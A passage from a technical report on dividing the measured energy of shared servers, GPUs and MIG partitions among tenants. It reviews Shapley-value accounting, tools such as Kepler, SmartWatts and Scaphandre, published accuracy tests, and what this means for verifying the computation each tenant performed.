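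The Shapley value alone does not determine each tenant's share, because the result depends on what would have happened without the tenants. If the provider would have switched the chip off, the first tenant to arrive causes the 85 watts of idle power, and averaging over both orders of arrival splits it equally between A and B, bringing their totals to 110 and 190 watts. If the chip would have stayed on anyway, neither tenant caused the idle power. If the provider installed the chip only because C wanted capacity in reserve, C caused at least some of the idle power.

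*Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (Schneider and Mattia, 2024) explains that Google installs machines to meet demand for available capacity. Google therefore charges a dedicated machine's idle power to its owner. It divides the idle power of shared machines among users according to the processor capacity, memory and storage each has reserved across the cluster, and divides active power according to processor use. How idle power is assigned matters a great deal because idle power makes up about 60% of the energy an average server uses.

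Schneider and Mattia illustrate the method with a cluster that draws 12 megawatts at night, half of it idle power. One user has reserved all the capacity, and another runs low-priority jobs on whatever is free. At night they use the processors equally. The method assigns each user 3 megawatts of active power, but it also assigns all 6 megawatts of idle power to the first, so the first user's total is three times the second's for the same processor use.

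This covers only the division among Google's internal users. Cloud providers must then divide the figures among their customers. Han and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google does this according to what each customer is billed, while Microsoft's Azure uses resource utilisation. Schneider and Mattia note that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used carbon-reporting standard, permits economic measures when physical data are unavailable or too costly to collect. A customer's figure may therefore depend on prices as well as electricity use.

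### When a neighbour arrives

Before B arrives, A is the only active tenant, so its share is all 95 watts of active power. When B starts work, A's share falls to 67.5 watts under the Shapley value and to 43 watts under the utilisation rule, although A's job has not changed. Only the unscaled stand-alone rule keeps A at 95 watts, but its shares do not add up to the metered power.

No rule can avoid this. If A's share must equal the meter reading when A is alone and must never depend on its neighbours, it has to be A's stand-alone draw. The same is true of B, so the two shares can sum to the measured total only if power is additive. Vamja and colleagues check their estimates partly by testing whether a partition's share stays the same when the load next to it changes. This test is useful for finding modelling errors, but a correct Shapley value would fail it whenever the workloads interact.

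A neighbour can also increase the energy attributed to a tenant. In *Fair-CO2*, Han, Kakadia and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of programs on a server with two Intel processors. When a gravity simulation shared the server with a geometry program, the simulation took 87% longer and the geometry program 39% longer. Under a rule like Google's, the simulation would be assigned energy for the extra time it held its reserved capacity, even though its neighbour caused much of the delay.

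Han and colleagues then simulated 10,000 sets of programs sharing servers. Carbon figures from the Google-like method differed from the Shapley value by 9.7% on average, and by about 32% for the worst-affected program in a set. An approximation based on the past slowdowns each program had experienced and caused reduced these differences to 1.7% and 5%. For the carbon from manufacturing the servers, the simpler method differed from the Shapley value by about 80% on average. The Shapley calculation charged more to programs that ran at busy times, because peak demand determines how many servers a provider needs.

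### Cooling and power for a whole building

In *A New Perspective on Energy Accounting in Multi-Tenant Data Centers*, Islam and Ren (2016) report that the cooling and power equipment tenants share can use 30% or even 50% of a data centre's energy. Operators usually divide this overhead among tenants according to their server energy or subscribed power capacity. Islam and Ren object that these methods can give different shares to two tenants who affect the overhead equally, which breaks the symmetry condition.

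They use measurements of a backup power supply whose losses, as a fraction of its capacity, follow

loss = 0.03455x² + 0.00959x + 0.03234

where x is the load, also as a fraction of capacity. The last term is a fixed loss that occurs whenever the unit is on. Chillers also use energy in a roughly quadratic way. For any such curve, ax² + bx + c, the Shapley value reduces to a simple formula:

φᵢ = xᵢ × (a × total load + b) + c ÷ n

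Here xᵢ is tenant i's load and n is the number of active tenants. With two tenants, the squared term in the loss includes a joint part, 2x₁x₂, which the Shapley value splits equally between them. Tenant 1's share of the squared term is x₁² + x₁x₂, or x₁ times the total load. The Shapley value therefore divides the variable loss in proportion to load. It divides the fixed loss equally among the active tenants.

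Suppose a one-megawatt unit serves a small tenant using 100 kilowatts and a large one using 300. The unit loses about 41.7 kilowatts, of which 32.3 are fixed. Dividing the whole loss in proportion to load would assign the small tenant 10.4 kilowatts. Under the Shapley value it is assigned 18.5, because the two tenants split the fixed loss equally.

However, Islam and Ren count each minimum set of servers, typically one rack, as a separate "tenant". If the large customer has three racks of 100 kilowatts each and the small one has a single rack, there are four equal players, and the small customer's share goes back to 10.4 kilowatts. The formula thus gives different answers for the same equipment, depending on whether companies or racks count as players.

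### Whether a true share exists

Dong, Lan and Zhong argue that the Shapley value is the "ground truth" for energy accounting because it is the only rule that meets the four conditions, which they regard as self-evident. They also used 50 days of phone records to compare their approximation of it with a common method that estimates energy from each app's use of the hardware. The two methods disagreed on 19 days about which app had used the most energy. When the researchers replayed those days without each method's top app in turn, removing the Shapley method's choice saved more energy every time.

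The test shows that the hardware-based method was incomplete, and the paper traces many of its errors to graphics-chip use that the method did not count. The test does not show that Shapley shares are correct, because removing an app measures the extra power it draws, and the test would therefore favour any rule that ranked apps by extra power.

The argument that no true share exists is stronger. In the GPU example, the 55-watt saving comes from running the two jobs together, and no better sensor could reveal how much of it belongs to A. The symmetry condition splits the saving equally, but someone who thinks savings should be proportional to stand-alone draw would assign the jobs 75.6 and 139.4 watts instead. That choice gives up linearity, which is a drawback for the accounting, but it does not contradict any measurement. Vamja and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for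 judging whether their division is fair, and Islam and Ren note that fairness has no uniform definition.

Even the stand-alone draw may reflect slightly different work than the shared run. Luo and colleagues found that a model's answer to the same request often changed in length depending on the other requests in the batch, though correcting for this changed the Shapley shares only slightly.

A fixed rule is enough for billing. The customer and the provider need figures that are predictable and easy to calculate, and that add up to the electricity used. They can settle disagreements about fairness in the price or the contract. Dong, Lan and Zhong found that, for managing a phone's energy budget, elaborate accounting rules did no better than very simple ones whose shares added up to the total.

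### Why verification needs more than a fixed rule

A fair bill may not show a verifier what a tenant's hardware did. If the verifier assumed the same energy per operation under both rules, A would appear to have done twice as much computation when energy was divided by reserved size as when it was divided by utilisation. Fixing the rule in advance would stop A from choosing the more convenient figure, but A's share would still depend on its neighbours. The provider would at least have to disclose the total reading, the reservations and the utilisation data along with the share, so that the verifier could recalculate it under other rules.

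Often the verifier could avoid dividing the reading. If both tenants declared their jobs, it could run those jobs together on a similar chip and compare the power draw with the recorded 300 watts. This would test the declarations jointly without deciding which tenant was responsible for the 55-watt saving.

Testing each job separately would be a weaker check. The jobs' separate draws add up to 270 watts above idle, so a verifier who didn't know how the jobs interacted might accept a chip reading of 335 watts, or 250 above idle, as consistent with the declarations. Idle power and the declared jobs would account for only 300 watts of that reading, and the other 35 could come from undeclared work.

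A large training run rarely shares its chips, so all five rules assign its tenant the whole active power, and the idle power can reasonably go to the same tenant. Overhead still needs a rule, but its effect is smaller. For the 100-kilowatt tenant in the power-supply example, the total is about 110 or 119 kilowatts, depending on the rule. A verifier could remove that difference by metering the servers directly.

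## Estimating shares on processors

Dividing a chip's energy among tenants requires a record of what each tenant did. On a server's main processors, the operating system already records how long each process (a running copy of a program) uses the processor. A container packages one or more processes with the files they need, and many containers can share one operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on clusters, places containers on servers in groups called pods.

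### From a counter to a tenant's total

Most tools follow the same steps. Suppose two tenants share a server with one processor, and the tool takes readings every ten seconds.

1. The tool reads the RAPL energy counter, which has risen by 1,500 joules since the last reading.
2. It subtracts idle energy. The empty server's processor drew 50 watts, so 500 joules are idle energy and 1,000 are active.
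3. It reads each process's processor time. Tenant A's web server used 8 seconds and its database 2, tenant B's program used 26, and the operating system used 4. The total is 40 seconds, because several cores ran at once.
4. It assigns active energy in proportion to processor time, which gives the four processes 200, 50, 650 and 100 joules.
5. It adds up the processes in each container and the containers of each tenant. A gets 250 joules and B gets 650.

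The operating system's 100 joules belong to neither tenant, so the provider needs a rule for assigning them, as it does for idle energy. If the processor reports memory energy separately, the provider divides it the same way, using each process's memory use instead of its processor time.

A server with two processors needs a separate calculation for each, since each has its own counter. Hè, Friedman and Rekatsinas (2023), in *EnergAt*, give the example of a task that used 30 of the 100 seconds of processor time on one processor and 180 of the 200 on the other. The processors used 30 and 50 joules respectively. Dividing each processor's energy separately gives the task 54 joules, while pooling the two gives it 56. The gap would be wider if the processors differed more in energy used per second of processor time.

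A bigger weakness is that the energy used per second of processor time varies. It is higher at a high clock speed and lower when two processes share a core. *METRION* (Weigell, Hornung and Bauer, 2025) cites a measurement in which two threads (streams of instructions) running together on one core used only about 15% more energy than one thread alone. Suppose three jobs run for the same length of time. One has a core to itself and uses 1 joule, while the other two share a second core and use 1.15 joules between them. Dividing the 2.15 joules by processor time gives each job about 0.72, which is 28% too low for the first job and 25% too high for each of the other two.

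*Power attribution*, the guide to the popular Kubernetes tool Kepler, recommends dividing power among workloads according to their processor time when the workloads are steady and have similar mixes of instructions. It advises caution when some workloads mostly compute and others mostly move data, or when they use specialised instructions.

### The main designs

Tools of this kind are older than Kubernetes. *Empirical Evaluation of ML Models for Per-Job Power Prediction* (Halder, Acharya and colleagues, 2024) describes Joulemeter, a 2010 tool that used linear models to estimate each virtual machine's power from hypervisor data. The hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines on a physical server.

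Other designs use the processor's event counters instead of processor time. These counters record completed instructions, clock cycles, and cache misses, which occur when the chip has to fetch data from main memory. *SmartWatts* (Fieni, Rouvoy and Seinturier, 2020) describes one such design, which is part of a toolkit called PowerAPI. The software fits a linear formula that predicts the processor's active power from the combined events of all containers, with separate weights for each clock speed. It then applies the formula to each container's own events. It also keeps comparing the prediction for the whole processor with RAPL, and refits the formula when the two differ too much.

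Even a recently fitted formula will miss the total slightly, so SmartWatts rescales the shares:

container's share = predicted share × measured active power ÷ predicted active power

If the formula predicts 30 watts for one container and 50 for another, but RAPL shows 100 watts of active power, SmartWatts rescales the shares to 37.5 and 62.5 watts. Fieni and colleagues report an average error below 3.5%. While it runs, SmartWatts tracks error as the gap between the predicted and measured totals. Rescaling closes that gap even if the formula divided the power incorrectly.

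Scaphandre uses a simpler method, splitting the RAPL reading in proportion to processor time. According to Weigell and colleagues, it includes idle energy in each application's figure. It can also help tenants of virtual machines, which often have no access to the physical server's power readings. Hubblo's *How scaphandre computes per process power consumption* explains that the host can pass its readings to the virtual machine, where the tenant can divide them among the programs inside. Any error in the host's figure carries over into the tenant's.

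### Kepler and its redesign

Kepler does the same job for Kubernetes clusters. In its original design (Amaral, Choochotkaew and colleagues, 2023), a small program in the operating system's kernel recorded what each process did. Kepler combined these records with power readings from RAPL, NVML or the server's controller, and used trained models where a machine had no such readings. Kepler's *Deep dive*, a page from the older documentation, adds that on physical servers Kepler divided processor energy in proportion to instructions and memory energy in proportion to cache misses. It assigned more of the idle energy to larger containers.

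The developers have since rewritten Kepler, starting with version 0.10.0, for reasons given in CNCF's *Kepler re-architected* (2026), a post from the foundation that hosts the project. The old version ran a program inside the operating system that needed privileges many companies refuse to grant, and it missed short-lived processes, so their energy went unreported. It also assumed a fixed set of RAPL domains that many processors don't have. The new version reads standard Linux files instead and detects which domains exist. It assigns only active processor energy to workloads. The developers call this an oversimplification and want to bring idle energy back in a clearer form. GPU monitoring is experimental, and the model for virtual machines still needs retraining.

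The post reports two tests. In the first, the old and new versions ran side by side on one physical server. The old version sometimes showed spikes of several kilowatts, more than the whole server was drawing, while the new version's estimates rose and fell with the server controller's reading. This is good evidence that the rewrite fixed a serious fault.

The second test compared the server's active power with the sum of the power Kepler assigned to processes, and the gap was essentially zero. This is much weaker evidence than the first test, although CNCF presents it as validation of the new design's accuracy. Fractions of a total always add up to the total, so the gap would also be zero if Kepler had assigned one tenant's energy to another.

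### Errors in published tests

Weigell and colleagues checked METRION against a better reference. They froze everything nonessential on a server with two Intel processors and ran one test workload at a time, so they didn't have to divide the energy between workloads. They took the rise in the RAPL counters minus idle energy as the workload's true active energy. METRION counts clock cycles and adjusts them for clock speed and core sharing. Its processor energy estimates were off by 9.5% on average over three workloads. Scaphandre's error was 32.4% and EnergAt's was 69.3%, and both tools underestimated the energy used.

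METRION was much less accurate for memory. Its error was about 16% for the workloads that used memory heavily and 95.6% for the one that mainly used the processor. It also made the workloads take 21% longer on average, which few providers would accept on paid servers.

*Nf-PEAK* (Thamm, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful recent test with other programs sharing the server. Nf-PEAK estimates the processor and memory energy of scientific workflows, which are chains of separate tasks, on Kubernetes clusters. Thamm and colleagues ran three workflows on four servers, first alone and then with an unrelated program that kept 8 of each server's 32 hardware threads busy. They ran Kepler alongside for comparison.

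| Workflow | Tasks | Nf-PEAK, alone | Nf-PEAK, with neighbour | Kepler, alone | Kepler, with neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNASeq (genetics) | 9, long | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Sarek (genetics) | 152, medium | 4.2% | 7.3% | 4.0% | 16.7% |
| Rangeland (satellite images) | 2,665, short | 14.9% | 19.1% | 34.8% | 47.4% |
| Average | – | 6.6% | 10.9% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

These figures come from Kepler 0.8.0, which predates the rewrite, so they may overstate the current version's errors, especially on short tasks. But the new version still divides active power in proportion to processor time, so a neighbouring workload should affect its shares in much the same way.

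Nf-PEAK also performed poorly on short tasks. On two servers, its error for Rangeland was 46.1%, and it assigned the workflow more energy than the servers had used. Taking readings more often did not help, and the extra monitoring raised energy use by up to 15%. Thamm and colleagues conclude that the method is unreliable for tasks shorter than 15 seconds.

The averages also make Nf-PEAK look steadier than it was. When the neighbouring workload ran alongside it, RNASeq took 6.5% longer, but the energy assigned to it rose by 26%. Sarek took 5.8% longer, and its assigned energy rose by 18.6%. The error percentages look smaller because Thamm and colleagues add the unassigned idle energy back to Nf-PEAK's figure before comparing it with the servers' total.

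Part of the rise may come from the formula. Like EnergAt, Nf-PEAK raises each process's share of processor time to a power below one, because a processor's power grows more slowly as it gets busier. Thamm and colleagues chose an exponent of 0.3 after calibrating it on their own machines. Suppose a job draws 100 watts of active power alone, and two identical jobs together draw 150. A proportional split gives each job 75 watts. With the exponent, each gets 0.5^0.3, or 81%, of the 150 watts, which is 122 watts. The first job's estimate therefore rises from 100 to 122 watts when the second job starts, and the two estimates add up to 244 watts when the jobs actually draw 150.

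An exponent of 0.585 would keep each job at 100 watts, but the sum would still be 50 watts too high. No exponent can fix both problems, because the two jobs' power is not additive.

All of these errors are relative to RAPL. If RAPL reads 20 to 30% low, as it did in Huo's tests, the shares include that error too.

### Why a correct total does not prove correct shares

Most published accuracy figures describe only a machine's total power. In *A Protocol to Assess the Accuracy of Process-Level Power Models*, Cadorel and Saingre criticise earlier researchers who argued that no true value exists for a single application, and then tested only whether their models could recover the power of the whole machine.

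Halder and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They ran eight pairs of programs on a server with a meter at the wall socket. Models trained on other programs predicted each program's power separately, and the researchers compared the sum with the meter reading. Linear models were off by 25% on average, and the best non-linear one by 7.3%. These figures measure the error in the sum, not in each program's share, so a model that overestimates one program by 20 watts and underestimates the other by 20 would show no error.

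The individual predictions were plausible. Sysbench, a benchmark program, drew 63 watts above idle when it ran alone, and the model attributed 46 or 50 watts to it depending on which program ran alongside it. A lower figure makes sense when programs compete for the same processor, but the experiment could not show whether the estimates were correct.

The same limit applies to AI inference on small devices. In *GreenPipe*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained power models for a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer without RAPL, using a USB power meter that took one reading a second. On image-recognition workloads not used in training, the error for the whole device was 6.3 to 9.4%, depending on the type of model. GreenPipe then divides active power among containers by a weighted sum of their resource use, and idle power by their number of processes. A tenant could therefore lower its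 idle share by doing the same work in fewer processes. Because the meter measures only the whole device, Wang and colleagues "do not claim validated per-container power accuracy".

Checking whether the shares add up to the total is more informative for tools that don't force them to match. EnergAt estimates each process separately, and on three workloads its figures added up to within 4.52% of the server's energy on average. Hè and colleagues still call this kind of validation "rather limited", since it gives no insight into any single process's figure. They also ran a job with and without a neighbour, and EnergAt's figure for the job barely changed. A stable figure can still be wrong, however, and Weigell and colleagues later found EnergAt to be 69.3% off on a different machine. EnergAt's exponents need tuning by hand for each machine, which may explain part of the gap.

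A better test would combine the two approaches. The provider would run job A alone, job B alone, and then both together, measuring active power each time. Suppose the results are 60, 70 and 100 watts. A adds 30 watts when it joins B, and B adds 40 when it joins A, so A's share should be between 30 and 60 watts and B's between 40 and 70. The exact shares depend on the rule used to divide the power. But a tool that reports 20 watts for A and 80 for B fails the test, even though its figures add up to 100, because it assigns B more power than B would have drawn alone.

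The comparison is valid only if the jobs do the same work at about the same speed in every run. A provider could run the test with sample jobs on a spare server and use the result as an error estimate for similar machines and workloads.

### Rented servers without access to the operating system

A provider that rents out whole physical servers, known as bare-metal servers, doesn't need to divide a server's energy use among tenants, because each server has only one. But the tenant controls the operating system, so the provider cannot read RAPL or the list of processes. The French company OVHcloud operates about 450,000 servers and rents out many of them this way. *PPEM-BM*, by Agusti, Caron and colleagues, describes how OVHcloud could estimate the power draw of these servers from processor temperature, which each server's controller reports without involving the operating system.

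Agusti and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 1,076 servers that had power sensors, to estimate the server's power from its temperature. These models had an average error of 2.7% on later data from the same server. For a server without a power sensor, a ranking program chooses the most suitable existing model based on the server's hardware and temperature record. This method had an average error of 11.5% on 216 servers held back for testing, compared with 14.6% for a model that used only hardware specifications and 37.8% for Boavizta, a public estimation tool.

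These results may not hold for the rest of the fleet, because the servers with power sensors were mostly high-end machines. OVHcloud also cools nearly all its servers with liquid, and air cooling could change how temperature relates to power. The method has an important advantage on dedicated hardware, because the provider needs neither the tenant's cooperation nor access to its software. But the study's hardware data cover processors, memory and storage, not GPUs. On an AI server, a provider would have to train new models on GPU temperatures, because it could infer little about the eight GPUs from the temperature of the main processor next to them.

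### How much of an AI server this covers

RAPL-based tools cover only the processors and memory, which use less than half of an AI server's energy. Hè and colleagues put the figure at more than 30% for machine learning on GPUs, but their sources date from 2020 to 2022, and GPUs now draw much more power. If the GPUs in the Brookhaven server were running at their full rating when the server's power peaked, everything else used a third of the power. That third also includes fans, network cards and conversion losses, so the processors and memory must have used less.

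Errors in dividing processor energy therefore matter less on such a server. If processors and memory use 15% of its energy, a tool that attributes 20% too much of that energy to a tenant, but is otherwise accurate, overstates the tenant's total by about 3%. This error does not arise for training runs on dedicated servers. The tools are more useful for the ordinary servers that prepare training data or run small models without a GPU, where processors do most of the computing.

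## Estimating shares of a GPU

GPUs track use by each workload less well than ordinary processors do. The data they record depends on how the provider shares the chip, but the power reading is always a single figure for the whole chip.

### What the chip reports

A program uses a GPU by sending it kernels, which are pieces of code that many cores run in parallel. *Berth* (2026), a paper on GPU scheduling, explains that under time-slicing, the scheduler runs one process's kernels until its time slice ends, then interrupts them and moves to the next process with work waiting. Kernels from two processes never run at the same instant. Under NVIDIA's multi-process service (MPS), the chip treats all the processes as one group and runs their kernels side by side. A MIG partition stays reserved for its tenant even when the tenant isn't using it.

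| Sharing method | Tenants running at one instant | Activity data | Power data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | One | Per process, but unreliable | Whole chip |
| MPS | Several | Often credited to the service, not its users | Whole chip |
| MIG | One or more per partition | Per partition | Whole chip |

Time-slicing should be the easiest kind of sharing to divide, because all the active power at any instant belongs to one tenant. But a slice usually lasts only a few milliseconds, and the power reading updates about ten times a second, so each reading blends many slices. A provider that knew how much time each tenant had received could still work out their separate power draws. Suppose tenant A gets 60% of the time in one second, when the chip averages 300 watts, and 30% in the next, when it averages 240. If each tenant's draw is steady, the two readings imply that the chip draws 380 watts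 while A runs and 180 while B runs. Splitting the first second's energy by time alone would give A 180 joules and B 120, although they used 228 and 72.

The provider needs an accurate record of GPU time to estimate each process's share. In *Questions on per-process GPU utilization*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asks how to monitor each process's share of a GPU, and the reply is that the per-process figure "is not accurate".

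With MPS, several tenants draw power at once, so even a perfect record of time would not be enough to estimate each tenant's share. GSE's *sharing gpu between workloads*, a vendor's guide, adds that monitoring tools often attribute the activity to the MPS server program, which makes each client's use harder to track.

MIG gives the best activity data. NVIDIA's monitoring tool, the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), reports how busy each partition's cores and memory are. The figures are relative to the partition's own size, so a two-slice partition that is 70% busy uses 20% of the chip. However, a user in another forum thread, *MIG Instances Utilization Calculation*, found that figures converted this way for different-sized partitions on one chip did not add up to the utilisation reported for the whole chip.

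According to NVIDIA's *Special Configurations*, a provider can also split a partition into "compute instances", which have their own cores but share the partition's memory and memory bandwidth.

### Newer chips and drivers

Activity data has improved since the A100, but the power reading still covers the whole chip. The sensor measures current on the board's supply lines, which feed every partition, so a driver update could only add an estimate for each one. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026), a study of MIG on a newer GPU with a 700-watt limit, still had to sample power for the whole chip. In *Using scopeId NVML_POWER_SCOPE_MEMORY with nvmlDeviceGetFieldValues*, a user queries an H100 for the power of its memory alone and gets an error that the chip does not support the request, though the same command works for the whole GPU.

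Wassermann and colleagues describe newer utilisation metrics that NVML offers on GPUs from the H100's generation onward. The software calculates them from counters that run continuously, so it does not miss short bursts of work, although samples must be at least 100 milliseconds apart. NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/dcgm-exporter 4.5.3-4.8.2* reports that in 2026 the program that passes DCGM readings to cluster monitoring systems gained per-process metrics for time-sharing and MIG. The release notes do not mention power for a process or partition.

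Some newer hardware provides less data. *DCGM-Exporter*, another forum thread, describes two containers time-sharing a GB10, a recent NVIDIA chip for small machines. The chip was 95% busy, and the monitoring software reported 95% for each container, along with identical power and temperature. The reply was that DCGM does not support the GB10 and that there are no plans to add support. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) reports that the chip has no hardware energy counters either, so anyone dividing its energy between workloads must start from an external meter or a coarse reading for the board.

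Monitoring programs inherit these gaps. Red Hat's *GPU Per-Process Power Metrics Support*, a feature request for the company's version of Kepler, proposes reporting GPU power for each process and leaves open whether the first release must cover MIG.

### Why activity does not convert directly into watts

Vamja and colleagues at IBM made the most detailed attempt to estimate the missing figures. They hoped to find a formula simple enough to run inside the GPU's driver. Such a formula would require power to follow activity in the same way for every workload, and the power of workloads sharing the chip to equal the sum of their individual power. Their tests showed that neither condition holds.

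The researchers first ran ten versions of a matrix multiplication, from naive to highly optimised, on a V100, an older NVIDIA chip, with its clock speed fixed. Of about 15 activity metrics, power was most closely related to how often the cores were active, how busy the 32-bit arithmetic cores were, and how much the memory was used. For each version, power rose linearly with 32-bit activity, but the slopes differed. The naive version drew 60 to 120 watts with the 32-bit cores 1 to 5% busy, while the best versions drew up to about 200 watts with them up to 80% busy. Splitting power among tenants in proportion to their arithmetic activity would therefore assign far too little to a tenant with inefficient code.

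For the second test, Vamja and colleagues wrote two artificial programs. One used the chip's cores for 32-bit numbers (FP32) and the other its separate cores for 64-bit numbers (FP64). Both kept their data on the chip so that memory traffic had little effect on power. When each program ran alone, power varied linearly with activity. They fitted a formula to each program's results and used the two formulas to predict the chip's power when both programs ran together. The chip drew much less than predicted. The gap was smaller when both programs used the same kind of core. Neither program used the tensor cores, which do most of the matrix arithmetic in AI, so the size of the gap may be different for two AI tenants.

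### Fitting a model and scaling it to the meter

Vamja and colleagues then trained machine-learning models on records of jobs that each ran alone on a whole GPU, to predict the chip's power from its activity metrics. To estimate a partition's share, they converted its activity to a fraction of the chip and gave that to the model as if the other partitions were idle.

The table shows the calculation for a two-slice and a three-slice partition on an A100. The idle power of 85 watts is the paper's measurement, and the other figures are invented. Subtracting the idle power from the meter reading of 275 watts leaves 190 watts of active power.

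| Step | Two slices (W) | Three slices (W) | Sum (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the chip's power with only this partition busy | 200 | 270 | – |
| Subtract all the idle power | 115 | 185 | 300 |
| Scale to the measured active power | 72.8 | 117.2 | 190 |
| Add idle power by partition size | 34 | 51 | 85 |
| Partition's total | 106.8 | 168.2 | 275 |

Before scaling, the predictions add up to 385 watts (300 active and 85 idle), 40% above the meter reading. Vamja and colleagues found an error of about this size in one test, which ran the language models Granite-3B on two slices and Llama-7B on three. They had trained their power model on other workloads, and the sum of its estimates missed the measured power by about 40% on average. Even before either job started, the sum was around 70 watts too high.

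As with SmartWatts, scaling corrects the total but keeps the ratio between the predictions. The resulting shares are correct only if the model is wrong by the same percentage for both partitions, as Vamja and colleagues acknowledge. That is doubtful, because the error at idle looks more like a fixed number of watts. If both active predictions in the table were 55 watts too high, the correct figures would be 60 and 130 watts. The scaled figures would then be 21% too high for the small partition and 10% too low for the large one, even though their total matched the meter.

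Even a perfect model would give only each partition's stand-alone draw scaled to the meter, which is one of several defensible rules.

Accuracy depended heavily on the training data. Models trained on Granite predicted Llama's power well, since both are language models doing similar work. A linear model trained on Llama often had errors above 90% when predicting the power of matrix multiplication. Training on all the workloads together gave the lowest errors on whole GPUs. For partitions, Vamja and colleagues also tried a separate model for each job, trained on the same job running alone on a full GPU. These models were no more accurate on average than the combined model, and using them requires the provider to know what each tenant is running. Adding detailed profiling data to the ordinary metrics improved the predictions, but collecting it slows the GPU too much for everyday use.

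### Learning from the partitions themselves

The last version of the IBM method trains a model while the tenants' jobs are running, with each partition's activity metrics as separate inputs and the chip's measured power as the target. To estimate one partition's share, the software sets the other partitions' activity to zero in the model, subtracts idle power, and scales the result as before. Training is quick, taking 1.8 seconds for the slowest type of model in an earlier test with 7,435 samples.

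Vamja and colleagues had no true shares to compare their estimates against, so they tested how steady each partition's estimate stayed. Under the earlier method, the active power assigned to the two-slice job shifted when the three-slice job started. When they used separate metrics for each partition, the average hardly changed. They then ran three language models on partitions of one, two and three slices, and stopped and restarted the two larger jobs. Restarting the three-slice job raised the earlier method's estimates for the other two jobs, while the newer method's estimates stayed much steadier.

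This is a real improvement for a customer who wants a predictable carbon report, though a steady share is not necessarily a correct one.

The method also requires the jobs to vary independently. If two tenants always started and stopped together, the records would contain no moment when only one was working, and many different divisions would fit the total equally well. Vamja and colleagues avoided this problem by starting their jobs at different times. In a cloud, ordinary customer turnover may provide enough variation. *OrigaMIG* (2026), a paper on assigning virtual machines to partitions, describes providers continually creating and removing partitions for users ranging from those running short batch jobs to long-lived tenants hosting their own language models. Two long-lived tenants with the same daily rhythm would be the hardest to separate.

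### Dividing by partition size

Providers can avoid modelling altogether. CEEMS is an open-source monitoring system that first estimated the energy and emissions of supercomputer jobs and later spread to cloud platforms (Paipuri, 2026, *CEEMS*). For MIG, it divides the whole chip's power in proportion to the number of cores in each partition (CEEMS, *Energy consumption estimation*). If a GPU with partitions of one, two and four slices draws 140 watts, CEEMS assigns them 20, 40 and 80 watts. For virtual GPUs that take turns on the chip, it divides the power equally among those that are active, so four active ones sharing the four-slice partition would get 20 watts each. Red Hat (2026) similarly divides the cost of a partitioned GPU by the number of slices each Kubernetes pod uses.

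A customer can check this arithmetic easily, and a model trained on the wrong workloads can do worse.

The rule ignores how hard each tenant's job works the chip, and it also assumes that every slice adds the same power. *Energy Efficient Scheduling of AI/ML Workloads on Multi Instance GPUs* (2026) measured a GPU's power draw as more of its slices became active. The first few slices added the most, and the increase beyond four of the seven was negligible. Part of this flattening may come from the chip's 250-watt power cap. How the slices were grouped mattered much less. Three single slices and one three-slice partition drew within 10% of each other, and usually within 5%. Coti (2025), in *Towards Green HPC?*, presents separate measurements, made with a constant workload on each slice, in which power also doesn't grow linearly with the number of slices.

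Suppose such a chip draws 235 watts when one tenant is using four slices, and 245 when a second tenant is also using the other three. Dividing the total by slice count assigns the second tenant 105 watts, although its work added only 10, and lowers the first tenant's share from 235 watts to 140. A bill could defensibly use either 105 or 10 watts for the second tenant, but the two figures would lead to very different estimates of how much computation it did.

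Partition size is also a poor guide to the amount of work done. In NVIDIA's tests of language models on fractions of a GPU, half a GPU delivered 77% of a full GPU's throughput. Someone who assumed it did half the work would underestimate its output by about a third.

### Predicting the total for a shared chip

A verifier that tests declared jobs as a group needs only the chip's total, and it could predict that total instead of rerunning the jobs together. Several research groups have built methods for predicting such totals, mainly to help providers decide which jobs to put on the same GPU.

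*The Utilization Fallacy and the Real Drivers of Carbon-Efficient Inference Serving* (Sinha, Liakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two or three AI models running together on the partitions of an A100. Adding up the power each model drew alone, after subtracting idle power, overestimated the power they drew together. The sum counts the cache, memory controllers and data links once for every model, but the partitions share these parts, which are active whenever any partition is working.

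To find the size of the double-counting, the researchers ran one, two and then three copies of the same model, each on a seventh of the chip. They put the fixed draw of these shared parts at about 25 watts, on top of 45 watts of idle power. If Pᵢ is the chip's power with only model i running, their equations reduce to

P = 70 + Σ (Pᵢ − 70)

Two models that draw 150 and 200 watts alone should draw 70 + 80 + 130 = 280 watts together, because 70 watts of each figure is shared. If only the 45 watts of idle power were shared, the total would be 45 + 105 + 155 = 305 watts.

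With less than two minutes of profiling for each model, the method's average error was 15% across four sets of models, and it still tended to overestimate. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the remaining error comes from assuming that the shared parts' activity adds up across models. Their paper reports the simple sum's error as 26% in one place and as an overestimate of 1.8 times in another. The 26% is easier to believe, because the correction subtracts only 25 watts for each model after the first, far too little to reduce an overestimate of 1.8 times to a 15% error.

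Their idle power also differs from the 85 watts that Vamja and colleagues measured on an A100 with more memory, at clock speeds above 1,200 megahertz. A provider should measure idle power on its own cards, at the clock speed they use when working, because an error in idle power changes every estimate of active power.

In *PEACE*, Han, Subhedar and colleagues (2026) made similar predictions for pairs of workloads sharing a V100 through MPS. They profiled each workload alone, then trained models on the power of pairs running together. Their data covered 121 pairs, each with nine ways of dividing the cores and three clock speeds, for a total of 3,267 combinations. The resulting system predicts the chip's total power for new pairs without profiling those pairs, but it does not divide that power between the two workloads.

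Predicting the total is of little use once a chip reaches its power limit, and ordinary work can come close to that limit. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* reports that seven copies of a quantum-computing simulator reached 670 watts on the 700-watt chip, and that a single language-model training job drew 500 to 650 watts. The partitions have separate cores and memory but share a power supply and, as Sinha and colleagues point out, a clock speed, so if the chip has to slow down to stay within its limit, every tenant slows down too. An undeclared job on a chip already at its limit might not raise the power reading at all, and the only sign of it would be that the declared jobs took longer.

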